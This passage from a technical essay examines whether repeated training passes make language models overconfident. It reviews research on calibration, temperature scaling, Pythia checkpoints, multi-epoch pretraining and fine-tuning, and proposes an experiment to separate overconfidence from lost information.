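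The difference can be large, as with the earlier classifier that made 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, and got 75% of each group right. Its calibration error is 0.071 nats per prediction. The best single temperature is about 1.7, which lowers the first group's confidence to 79% but also lowers the second group's to 56%, when it should have gone up. This temperature removes only 0.030 nats, less than half of the error. The top-token correction would do much better here because it could bring both groups close to 75%.

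The top-token correction keeps the relative probabilities of all the other tokens, so it can't fix mistakes among them. The two more flexible corrections can if there is enough text to fit them, which isn't guaranteed with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. In an earlier test, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a larger correction network, which raised the small Pythia model's loss by 246 units. When they used separate validation text to decide whether to apply the correction, they left the model unchanged, so the gain was zero. Vector scaling later produced a gain of 3.6 units in the same model.

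A better correction might reveal more miscalibration. I doubt it would reveal much ordinary overconfidence, since temperature scaling and the top-token correction are both well suited to detecting that. Any remaining miscalibration is more likely to concern particular tokens or contexts.

Some of the gains may also come from differences between the test text and the Pile, rather than from training. The test passages are web text from 2026, while the Pile is an older mixture of 22 sources. Some tokens will be more or less common in the new text, and vector scaling can correct for that even if the model was perfectly calibrated on the Pile.

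### One model over the course of training

The 2017 networks became overconfident late in training, so it is useful to track a language model's calibration during training too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tested checkpoints from update 256 to the last, at update 143,000, mostly doubling the number of updates each time.

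To measure next-token calibration, one study drew 100,000 samples from the Pile's development and test sets and had the model predict one token in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell very early in training and stayed low, while accuracy kept rising.

In the CIFAR-10 run of Mukhoti and colleagues, by contrast, ECE rose well before the end of about 123,000 updates. Pythia was trained for more updates than that without a similar rise. The two runs differ in almost every other way, but Pythia's training shows that many updates are not enough by themselves to make a network overconfident.

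On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ECE fell for most of training but rose at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest the rise may be a sign of overfitting, but they couldn't check because Pythia has no later checkpoints.

Repetition probably doesn't explain this rise. Zhu and colleagues describe 1,000 updates as one epoch, but with Pythia's batch size that is only 2.1 billion tokens, or less than 1% of the Pile. They name the Pile as the training data and don't mention the deduplicated version. If they used a standard model, it never finished its first pass. A model trained on the deduplicated version would have begun its second pass near update 98,700, well before their second-last checkpoint at update 128,000.

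Pythia's accuracy on MMLU was also barely above chance, which is 25% with four options. At that accuracy, ECE mostly measures how far the model's average confidence is from 25%. A slight shift in the model's preference for one letter could raise the ECE without any memorization of the training text.

### How the prompt changes the result

Many of the best-known calibration measurements of base models use questions rather than ordinary text. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers with letters in the prompt and took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that answer.

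The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, including some that were very hard for them. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases. But it got much worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", which even the largest model was biased against choosing. On true-or-false questions, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

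These models were pretrained on 850 billion tokens. This total includes any repeated tokens, so we can't infer from it how many passes the models made over their data.

Measured calibration also depends on whether the prompt contains examples. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested Llama base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models were underconfident on MMLU with no examples when the answers were plain letters, but well calibrated with five worked examples.

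The examples didn't change the models' weights, so they can't have undone any damage from training. He and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer) = P(answer | the reply starts with a letter) × P(the reply starts with a letter)

After a multiple-choice question, a base model might write a sentence instead of an answer letter. Suppose it has a 30% chance of starting with a letter, and when it does, it picks B 80% of the time. Its measured confidence in B is then 24%. If B is right for 80% of such questions, the model seems underconfident by 56 percentage points, although its choice among the answers is perfectly calibrated. Including five examples in the prompt makes it nearly certain that the reply will start with a letter, which removes most of the apparent error.

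He and colleagues found that the total probability of all the letters was low when the prompt had no examples. They also put the letters in brackets and ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so the model only had to supply the letter. This narrowed the difference between prompts with and without examples.

The wording of the answers also affects measured calibration when the options aren't labelled with letters. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated on question answering, and that phrasing each candidate answer in several ways improved their calibration. Some of the original error therefore came from how the question was posed, and that part is not evidence of overfitting in pretraining.

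Nakkiran and colleagues avoided both problems by letting the model answer freely and grouping the sampled answers by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered with a single word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step.

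The instruction-trained versions of these models were not reliably calibrated in any style. He et al. likewise found every post-trained Llama model they tested had a higher ECE than its base model. Kadavath et al. saw severe miscalibration after reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's preferences between answers), and a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it. The pretraining stayed the same in each of these comparisons, so a chatbot's overconfidence is little evidence of how often its base model was trained on the same text.

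*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% to its answers to medical licensing questions, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but comparisons between released products are hard to use because the models can differ in their pretraining data and post-training as well as in size.

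### BERT, a model with many passes

BERT was trained on about 40 passes over its text, according to Komatsuzaki, so it should be a useful counterexample. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognizing paraphrases, and commonsense reasoning. Both models were well calibrated on data similar to their training data for each task, even before temperature scaling.

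So 40 passes in pretraining don't rule out good calibration later. But BERT's passes aren't equivalent to those of a next-token model, because BERT learns by predicting only the words hidden from it. According to the paper that introduced RoBERTa, BERT's developers made ten copies of the text with different words hidden in each, so BERT saw each copy about four times over 40 passes. If each copy hid about 15% of the words, BERT had to predict the average word only about six times, though some of those predictions repeated exactly the same gaps. The different copies are a little like the random crops and flips that slow memorization in image networks, but with far less variety.

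BERT's pretraining also doesn't teach it to label pairs of sentences, so it was fine-tuned for these tasks before being tested, as were the image networks pretrained on JFT-300M. It could have been badly overconfident when predicting hidden words in new text and still have done well on these tasks.

### What the two Pythia runs could show

These measurements are all consistent with the single-pass hypothesis, but they don't test it, because several rival explanations also predict good calibration here. Testing it requires comparing two language models that differ only in how often they saw the same text.

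The two versions of Pythia look like such a pair. Biderman and colleagues found no evidence that the second pass lowered scores on various benchmarks. But benchmark scores mostly reflect accuracy, and the 2017 networks became more accurate while their log loss got worse. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much the standard and deduplicated models' predictions differ, but their calibration tests used only one Pythia model of each size.

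Comparing the final models wouldn't isolate the effect of repetition, because text appeared about 1.45 times on average in both runs, counting near-duplicates. A better test would compare the deduplicated models just before update 98,700, when their second pass began, with the same models some time after it. The standard models at the same updates could serve as a control, because they didn't begin a second pass at that point. If ECE on new text rose after update 98,700 in the deduplicated models but not in the standard ones, repetition would be the likely cause.

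Finding no change would be much less informative, because the second pass covered less than half of the data, and the Vision Transformer trained on reused CIFAR-5m images was probably still well calibrated after about eight full passes.

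## Language models pretrained repeatedly on the same text

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, repeated text far more than Pythia's developers did. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens. Like Pythia, the model was autoregressive, meaning it predicted each token from the ones before it. Its held-out log loss eventually rose, but its accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving. This pattern is the closest counterpart in language models to the 2017 ResNet's training curve on CIFAR-100.

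Ni and colleagues also tracked the log loss on the answer options. After 3,600 updates (a little over one pass at their usual batch size), the loss was already much lower on the right options than on the wrong ones. Both losses later rose, but the loss on the wrong options rose faster, so the gap widened.

### Higher loss and higher accuracy

The loss on every answer option can rise because the options are only a few of the texts that could follow a question, and the model can shift probability from all of them to other texts. Its accuracy depends only on which option has the lowest loss.

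Overconfidence alone can produce most of this pattern. Suppose that after a question, a model gives 30% probability to the first token of the right option, 10% to the first token of the wrong option, and 60% to a token that belongs to neither. Suppose also that further training then doubles the model's logits and changes nothing else.

| | Neither option | Right option | Wrong option | Loss on right | Loss on wrong | Margin |
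|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.20 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| Logits doubled | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.63 | 3.83 | 2.20 |

Both losses rise and the margin doubles, although the model has learned nothing. A temperature of 2 would undo the change.

Doubling the logits can't raise accuracy, however, because it doesn't change the ranking of the options. The real model's accuracy did rise, so it must have learned something from the later passes. Ni and colleagues see the widening margin as a sign of this learning, but the rise in accuracy is better evidence, since larger logits alone would also widen the average margin.

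They offer overconfidence as "one plausible explanation" for the rising loss. On their account, repetition makes the model too confident about certain stretches of text, which raises the loss sharply when it is wrong. They also suggest that misplaced confidence about unimportant tokens hardly affects the final answer.

These are conjectures, and the loss curves can't confirm them because log loss also rises when a model misses information. A model could get worse at predicting ordinary web text while getting better at benchmark questions.

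Another of their experiments is ambiguous for a similar reason. They trained models for 96 passes on text of low, medium or high quality. Better text gave better benchmark results, but the medium-quality text gave the lowest validation loss. They suggest that overconfidence can distort this loss. But the validation text came from C4, a different web collection from the training text, so the medium-quality text may have given the lowest loss because it resembled C4 most closely.

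Repeating the data also reduced the accuracy of larger models. After 96 passes over 1 billion unique tokens, an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters did worse on the benchmarks than one with 1 billion parameters.

### When repetition starts to hurt

Repeated text can be less useful to a language model than fresh text long before another pass would leave the model worse than if training had stopped.

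Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the first effect by asking how much fresh text would have done the same job. If a model processes D tokens in total, of which U are unique, the value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same held-out loss in a single pass. A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones, and 0 means that they are worthless.

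In the main experiments, each token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. With four passes over 1 billion tokens, each repeated token was worth an average of 0.81 fresh tokens to a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 to one with 1 billion. The 3 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth about 2.4 billion fresh tokens to the small model and 1.8 billion to the large one.

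The usual rule of thumb comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that up to about four passes cost very little compared with fresh text. According to Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, their fitted formula for K passes over U unique tokens is

effective data = U × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−(K − 1)/15.39))]

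Under the fitted formula, four passes over a dataset count as 3.7 datasets of new text, and 64 passes count as 16.1. Repeated passes can count as at most 16.4 datasets, and another pass never does harm. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the fit excluded most of the runs that overfitted.

To describe those runs as well, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and added a penalty for repetition. Their simplest formula for the held-out loss of a model with N parameters is

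L = E + A/N^α + B/(UK)^β + P(K − 1)N/U

E is the irreducible loss. The next two terms are the costs of having too small a model and too little training, and the last is the penalty. More passes reduce the third term but increase the fourth. Setting the slope with respect to K to zero gives the number of passes with the lowest loss:

K^(1+β) = βB × U^(1−β) / (PN)

If β is 0.3, for example, doubling the dataset allows about 45% more passes, while doubling the model cuts the number by about 40%. Doubling both lowers it by only about 15%. Chai and Xiong observed roughly this pattern. With unique data fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 to 4 as models grew from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, but it barely changed when the data grew in proportion to the model.

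The formula is only a first approximation. Lovelace and colleagues got a better fit by letting each extra pass add a larger penalty than the one before.

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum held-out loss sooner.

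In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Its loss was lowest at pass 16 and rose for the rest of the 100 passes. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so this rise, unlike the one in the older image experiments, did not depend on a cut in the learning rate.

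| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes at lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | fixed for each comparison | 10–100 million | 9–14 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues, standard weight decay | 150 and 300 million | 200 million | 8 |
| Kim and colleagues, standard weight decay | 600 million and 1.4 billion | 200 million | 4 |
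| Chai and Xiong | 127 million | 1 billion | about 15 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion | about 4 |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues followed a single run, whereas Kim and colleagues, like Chai and Xiong, trained a separate model for each number of passes and lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run. Kim and colleagues also tried only powers of two for the number of passes.

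Yan and colleagues explain part of this with a theoretical analysis of linear regression. In their simplest case, the number of passes that are nearly as good as fresh data grows with the logarithm of the dataset size. They found the same logarithmic growth in language models trained on up to 200 billion repeated tokens.

But in this theory, extra passes eventually stop helping without becoming harmful. The number of weights stays fixed as the dataset grows, so the model can't memorize the labels, and its excess loss settles at a level proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples. The theory therefore helps explain why repeated text becomes less useful, but not why the loss rises.

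Most base models are probably nowhere near the turning point. Chai and Xiong found that the extra loss compared with fresh text depended almost entirely on

z = (K − 1)N / U

The value of z was about 0.03 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated text and 42 for the model that Ni and colleagues trained for 64 passes. Both models fall outside the range of sizes or passes that Chai and Xiong used to fit the relationship, but the difference in z is so large that Pythia's partial second pass probably did very little harm.

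The pattern of repetition matters as well as the average number of passes. With the same model size and token counts, Chai and Xiong raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte by replaying pieces of the dataset consecutively. Concentrating the repeats on fewer samples also raised it. According to Ni and colleagues, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) had already provided evidence that repeating a small fraction of the data can do disproportionate harm. Repeating a small source many times could therefore harm a base model even if its training averages close to one pass over the data.

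### Where the loss rises

All of these curves show total log loss. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured loss in more detail in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*. They continued pretraining an existing model on 100 million tokens of mathematical text mixed with general text, and divided the validation tokens by how confident the original model was about them. Over up to 180 passes through the mathematical text, the loss on the most predictable half of the tokens quickly fell and stayed near zero, while the loss on the least predictable quarter fell at first and then rose markedly.

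The earlier toy case with two possible tokens suggests why. Suppose a model memorizes one label per context and gives it 99% probability. The table shows how much this hurts its predictions of fresh labels from the same contexts.

| True probability of the likelier token | Lowest possible loss | Loss after memorizing | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.045 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 1.940 | 1.329 |

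Memorizing does about 30 times as much damage when the next token's true probability is 70% as when the token is nearly certain, because the stored label is then nearly always right.

Temperature scaling would recover most of the 1.329 nats in the second row, so this finding fits the overconfidence explanation well. But it doesn't establish that explanation, because a model that lost useful information about the context would also do worse mainly on unpredictable tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to predictable tokens dominating the later training.

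Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained model and tested it on mathematical reasoning, where it has to write out a solution. Unlike in the 64-pass run, accuracy peaked at about 50 passes and then fell sharply as validation loss began to rise. The type of test may explain the difference, because one wrong token can spoil a written solution, while a multiple-choice answer is still correct if the model ranks the right option highest. However, the two experiments also used different data and models.

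Within a text, repetition does the most harm on unpredictable tokens, but it may not do the most harm on unpredictable kinds of text. Chai and Xiong trained separate models on different sources and found that the models trained on more predictable sources degraded faster with repetition. However, the sources differed in much more than predictability.

### Averaging several models

One remedy for overfitting is to train several models on the same text, each with different random initial weights or a different data order, and average their logits. The log loss of the resulting ensemble is never higher than the mean log loss of the individual models, because log loss is a convex function of the logits.

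Averaging also lowers confidence mainly where the models disagree. If two models choose between two tokens and each gives 95% to a different one, the average gives 50% to both. If they both give 95% to the same token, the average is still 95%. Using a single temperature to lower confidence would lower it in both cases.

Yang and colleagues found that averaging reduced the late rise in held-out loss and allowed more passes before it began. Four models together had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width, with the same training compute. To explain this, they analyzed a simpler kind of model trained on squared error, for which the loss of an average of M models is

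L = C_cross + (C_self − C_cross) / M

C_self is the expected squared error of one model. C_cross is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input, so it measures the error they share. When there are as many weights as training examples, only the part of the error that differs between models keeps growing late in training, and averaging M models divides this part by M.

Averaging can't remove errors that all the models share. If every model has memorized the same label and gives it a probability of 99%, the average does too. The success of averaging in real language models therefore suggests that much of the damage late in training differs from one model to the next, whereas in the toy case of pure memorization all the models would share it.

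Kim and colleagues obtained a loss of 3.57 with their best single 300-million-parameter model and 3.32 by averaging eight models of that size. When they tuned the members for a very large ensemble, training each one for more passes with less weight decay worked better. Each member then overfits more, but averaging corrects for it.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from calibration. Averaging can change which token is most likely, so it can also reduce missed information. It can also make confidence too low. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and two models have independent evidence for the same answer, each justifying 75% confidence. The combined evidence justifies 90%, but averaging the models' logits gives only 75%.

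### Weight decay, noise and diffusion

Stronger weight decay limits the growth of the weights more directly. The usual value in language-model pretraining is 0.1, but with 200 million unique tokens, Kim and colleagues found that the best values ranged from 0.8 to 3.2 and increased with model size. With this stronger decay, the best number of passes doubled, from 8 to 16 for the two smaller models and from 4 to 8 for the two larger ones.

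Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced their penalty coefficient P by about 70%. If everything else in their simplest formula stayed the same and β were 0.3, this would allow about 2.5 times as many passes.

Stronger weight decay also improved calibration in the 2017 image experiments. It might do the same in language models, but a lower held-out loss doesn't show this, because weight decay could also lower the loss by making a model rely on patterns that generalize better.

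Dropout is useful when text is scarce. It only slowed learning in Komatsuzaki's single-pass runs, but Ni and colleagues found that it improved autoregressive models trained for 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Hiding 10% of the input tokens also helped, although hiding too many made the models much worse.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of varying the text between passes. They always tested the model on ordinary next-token prediction.

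| Change during training | Lowest held-out loss | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, mostly the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Move the middle of half the sequences to the end | 3.947 | 16 |

The best combination used reversed sequences, predictions further ahead and a low rate of random replacement, and reached a loss of 3.805. Moving the middle of a sequence to the end lowered the minimum loss slightly but didn't delay overfitting, and by pass 40 the loss was higher than with no change.

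Like random crops and flips of images, these changes make it harder to fit the exact training examples. But some of them may also lower confidence directly. A model trained with 15% of its context wrong should be less confident than is justified when the context is clean. This would offset overconfidence from repetition and could hide it, as label smoothing does in image classifiers.

Diffusion language models vary the training task much more than models that always predict the next token. They learn to restore text in which a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, is hidden. A sequence of L tokens has 2^L possible patterns of hidden tokens, so a model is rarely trained on exactly the same task twice, even when the text repeats.

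Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters for 480 passes over the same 1 billion tokens. It reached 56% accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and 33% on MMLU, with no clear sign that it had stopped improving. Their autoregressive model reached 41% on HellaSwag and 29% on MMLU.

Diffusion only postpones overfitting, though. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that validation loss eventually rose for every combination of model size and dataset, but more slowly in smaller models. Ni and colleagues also saw overfitting when they trained large enough diffusion models on small enough datasets for up to 1,000 passes.

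The later onset is consistent with a benefit from not repeating the exact prediction task, but it doesn't show whether diffusion models are better calibrated. Their training loss is an upper bound on the log loss of the text, so we can't compare it directly with an autoregressive model's loss. They also process the text differently and use far more compute, and either difference could explain some of their advantage.

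### A test of calibration at each checkpoint

No study seems to have reported an ECE or a fitted temperature for successive checkpoints of a language model pretrained repeatedly on the same text. Zhu and colleagues measured ECE at Pythia's checkpoints, but the ones they measured were probably all within a single pass. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* compares different numbers of passes, but only in fine-tuning.

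Calibration is straightforward to measure during training. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tracks expected calibration error over all test tokens while models learn artificial languages generated by a grammar, and finds that the error falls during training. That experiment didn't study repeated data, but a grammar would suit one that did, because it can generate unlimited fresh text from known probabilities.

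A test on ordinary text could use the same model and dataset size as Chen and colleagues. One copy of the model would make 100 passes over 75 million tokens, and another would make a single pass over 7.5 billion tokens from the same source. Each copy would process only 2.5% as many tokens as each Pythia model did. Both would use the same learning rates and the same batch size, so that they receive the same number of updates.

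At the end of each pass, or after the same number of updates for the copy on fresh text, the researchers would:

1. Measure accuracy, log loss and ECE on held-out text from the same source.
2. Fit a temperature on one half of that text and measure the log loss again on the other half, then swap the halves.
3. Compare how the log loss changes over training before and after temperature scaling.

If repetition causes overconfidence, the fitted temperature should rise in the first copy of the model and stay near 1 in the second. If the first copy's held-out loss rose from 4.00 to 4.50 nats, but only from 3.98 to 4.05 after temperature scaling, average overconfidence would account for 0.43 of the 0.50-nat rise. The cause would instead be missed information, or miscalibration that a single temperature cannot correct, if the loss rose just as much while the temperature stayed near 1.

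An even simpler check of calibration, which needs no fitting, is to compare a model's average entropy on held-out text with its average log loss. The entropy of the model's probabilities is the log loss it would average if the text were drawn from those probabilities. If the model is calibrated, the two averages are equal. A log loss above the entropy means that the model is overconfident.

This check is closely related to temperature scaling. At T = 1, the slope of the loss as a function of 1/T equals the average log loss minus the average entropy, so the best temperature is 1 when the two are equal. Guo and colleagues found that the entropy of their image classifier fell as it overfitted to log loss, and that temperature scaling raised the entropy and lowered the loss. Plotting entropy and log loss over a language model's training would provide strong evidence on whether Ni and colleagues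 are right about overconfidence.

A single temperature could still miss errors that go in opposite directions. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) reports that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, miscalibration varies with the type of token, and that one temperature often leaves models overconfident. Base models may not have this problem, but the loss on predictable and unpredictable tokens diverged so much under repetition that fitting a separate temperature to each group would be sensible. The tokens should be grouped using a third model, trained on other text, so that the groups stay the same throughout training.

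The experiment would also need to control for the learning rate, because image classifiers often became overconfident just after it was cut. The researchers could keep the rate constant in the main runs and start short side runs from several checkpoints, with the rate falling to zero in each. Measuring calibration before and after each side run would separate the effect of more passes from that of smaller updates.

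## Fine-tuning language models on the same examples several times

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, often questions with written answers. Researchers have measured calibration after different numbers of fine-tuning passes. Several passes are normal. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) lists two passes for Olmo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, and 15 for LIMO, which was fine-tuned on a small curated set of reasoning examples.

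Fine-tuning on written answers usually minimizes the same log loss as pretraining, so Nakkiran and colleagues predict that models will be calibrated after either, at least on data like the training data. They make no such prediction for reinforcement learning. Their prediction for fine-tuning assumes that training lowers the expected loss on new examples, but training repeatedly on a few thousand examples may lower only the training loss.

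### One, three and five passes

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues studied how training on rare examples affects a model's ability to find new materials. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They measured rarity by the monofact rate, the share of training examples whose chemical system (a set of elements, such as hydrogen and oxygen) appears only once in the training set, and made training sets with rates from 0% to 100%.

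They first trained the model on 10,000 examples in a single pass, then on 4,000 examples with written-out reasoning for one, three or five passes. To estimate the model's confidence, they sampled 16 answers to each test question and counted how often each formula came up.

After one pass, expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same at every monofact rate. After three or five passes, it rose with the monofact rate, so the extra passes harmed calibration most when the majority of chemical systems appeared only once.

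The earlier toy case of stored labels may explain this. When a chemical system appears in several examples with different formulas, repeating them pulls the model towards all of those formulas, whereas a system that appears once always pulls it towards the same one. The explanation is only partial, because the model can also use the other properties in the question to distinguish the examples.

At low monofact rates, the model found more of the test materials after three or five passes than after one. It found fewer at high rates, where calibration also worsened most, so the extra passes didn't simply trade calibration for accuracy.

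There are three reasons for caution, besides the extra updates that come with extra passes. Training sets with more monofacts can also contain more distinct chemical systems, and Uzunoglu and colleagues controlled for this only in single-pass training. Confidence was measured from 16 answers per question, so it moves in steps of 6.25 percentage points. The test materials came from a database snapshot ten months newer than the training data, and in a sample of 1,000 of them, 72% belonged to chemical systems that the training data did not contain. The model may therefore have become overconfident mainly about unfamiliar chemistry, with much less change in its calibration on data like its training data.

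### Ten passes over worked solutions

In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The table compares the model after three passes and after ten. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and the other six tests are less similar to the training data.

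| | After 3 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Average accuracy on six other tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| ECE | 14.5% | 20.4% |

The perplexity of the reference solutions to the GSM8K problems was about 4.5 times as high after ten passes. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so the loss had risen by about 1.5 nats per token, while accuracy hardly changed. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorization. They point out that a problem often has several valid solutions, so a model can assign a very low probability to the wording of the reference solution and still reach the right answer.

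The ECE values are hard to interpret because Ruan and colleagues measured the model's confidence as the average probability of the tokens in a solution, which is not its probability of getting the answer right. If a solution has 100 tokens and the model gives each one 95%, the average is 95%, but the probability of that exact solution is 0.6%. The probability of reaching the same answer by any route is higher than that. The change between passes is more informative. After ten passes, most solutions had an average token probability above 90%, with no matching improvement in accuracy.

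Adjusting the temperature probably wouldn't have repaired all of the damage. Ruan and colleagues drew several solutions to each problem and had another model pick the best. With three or more solutions per problem, the model did better after three passes than after ten. Raising the ten-pass model's sampling temperature, to as high as 2.0, did not close the gap. If that model had only been too confident on average, one of those temperatures should have nearly closed it. The model had probably also lost information about alternative solutions.

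They found the same pattern when fine-tuning on code. Over ten passes, perplexity rose from 1.66 to 4.08 while accuracy rose from 38% to 51%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 after two passes to 40.5 after ten while accuracy stayed between 22% and 25%. This result is less convincing because guessing among four options would also give 25%.

Higher learning rates made perplexity rise sooner. This seems to be the opposite of what happened with the image classifiers, which often became overconfident just after a cut in the learning rate. Perhaps all the usual fine-tuning rates are low enough for a model to fit individual examples, and a higher rate only makes it do so faster.

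As a remedy, Ruan and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by one minus the token's probability, which gives the formula for focal loss with γ = 1. After ten passes, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary training, and accuracy was similar. As with the image classifiers, this doesn't prove that the model memorized less, because focal loss lowers confidence whether or not the model memorizes less.

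### Repetition or forgetting?

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied six factors, including the number of training steps, the amount of data and the size of the model. During fine-tuning, confidence kept increasing whether or not the predictions were correct, much as it did in the CIFAR-10 network that Mukhoti and colleagues followed. Chen, Yuan and colleagues concluded that these models don't learn to be calibrated during training, and noted that this seemed to conflict with earlier claims that pretraining and larger size improve calibration.

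Overconfidence after fine-tuning could have causes other than repetition. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports that pretrained models are well calibrated at predicting hidden words, and attributes their overconfidence after fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what they learned in pretraining. Methods that preserved the pretrained features improved calibration. A model could forget just as much during a single pass over new examples, so if this explanation is right, single-pass fine-tuning could also make it overconfident.

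The matched design of the CIFAR-5m experiments could distinguish between the two explanations. Kopiczko and colleagues used this design for fine-tuning but did not measure calibration. They found that training many times on the same 200 examples caused less forgetting, as measured by MMLU accuracy, than training once on larger datasets. If the repeated runs were also more overconfident, this kind of forgetting would not explain the overconfidence well.

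### More passes, better reasoning

There is good indirect evidence that language models can become overconfident when fine-tuned on the same examples many times. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned base models on long written-out reasoning and measured loss and entropy on 1,000 held-out examples from the same dataset. As the number of passes increased, the held-out loss rose and the entropy of the predictions fell, so loss minus entropy grew. This difference is zero in a calibrated model and positive in an overconfident one. Unless the single-pass models were strongly underconfident, the models trained for many passes were therefore overconfident about held-out tokens.

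They were also much better at answering questions. The table shows the average accuracy on GPQA and two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. Every model received 51,200 updates, each on one example.

| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
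| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the models predicted nearly every training token correctly. Olmo3-7B predicted 98% of training tokens correctly after 16 passes. The smallest model reached that point first and then lost most of its accuracy gain.

Much of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers, which Kopiczko and colleagues cut off at 30,000 tokens. Olmo3-7B models trained for a single pass finished 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 passes. The researchers give a full breakdown for GPQA, based on 792 attempts by each model.

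| Passes | Finished | Right | Right, as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

The number of correct answers tripled, but the share of finished answers that were correct did not rise. The single-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case the last column understates the improvement. Still, repetition seems to have taught the model to finish its reasoning more than to reason better. In another of their experiments, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests this.

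Overconfidence can also raise accuracy directly when a model answers by sampling. Suppose 100 questions have two plausible answers each, and a model prefers the right one on 60 of them. If the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60% each time, it is calibrated, and its sampled answers are right on 52 questions on average. If it gives the same answers a probability of 99.9%, it is overconfident, but the average rises to about 60.

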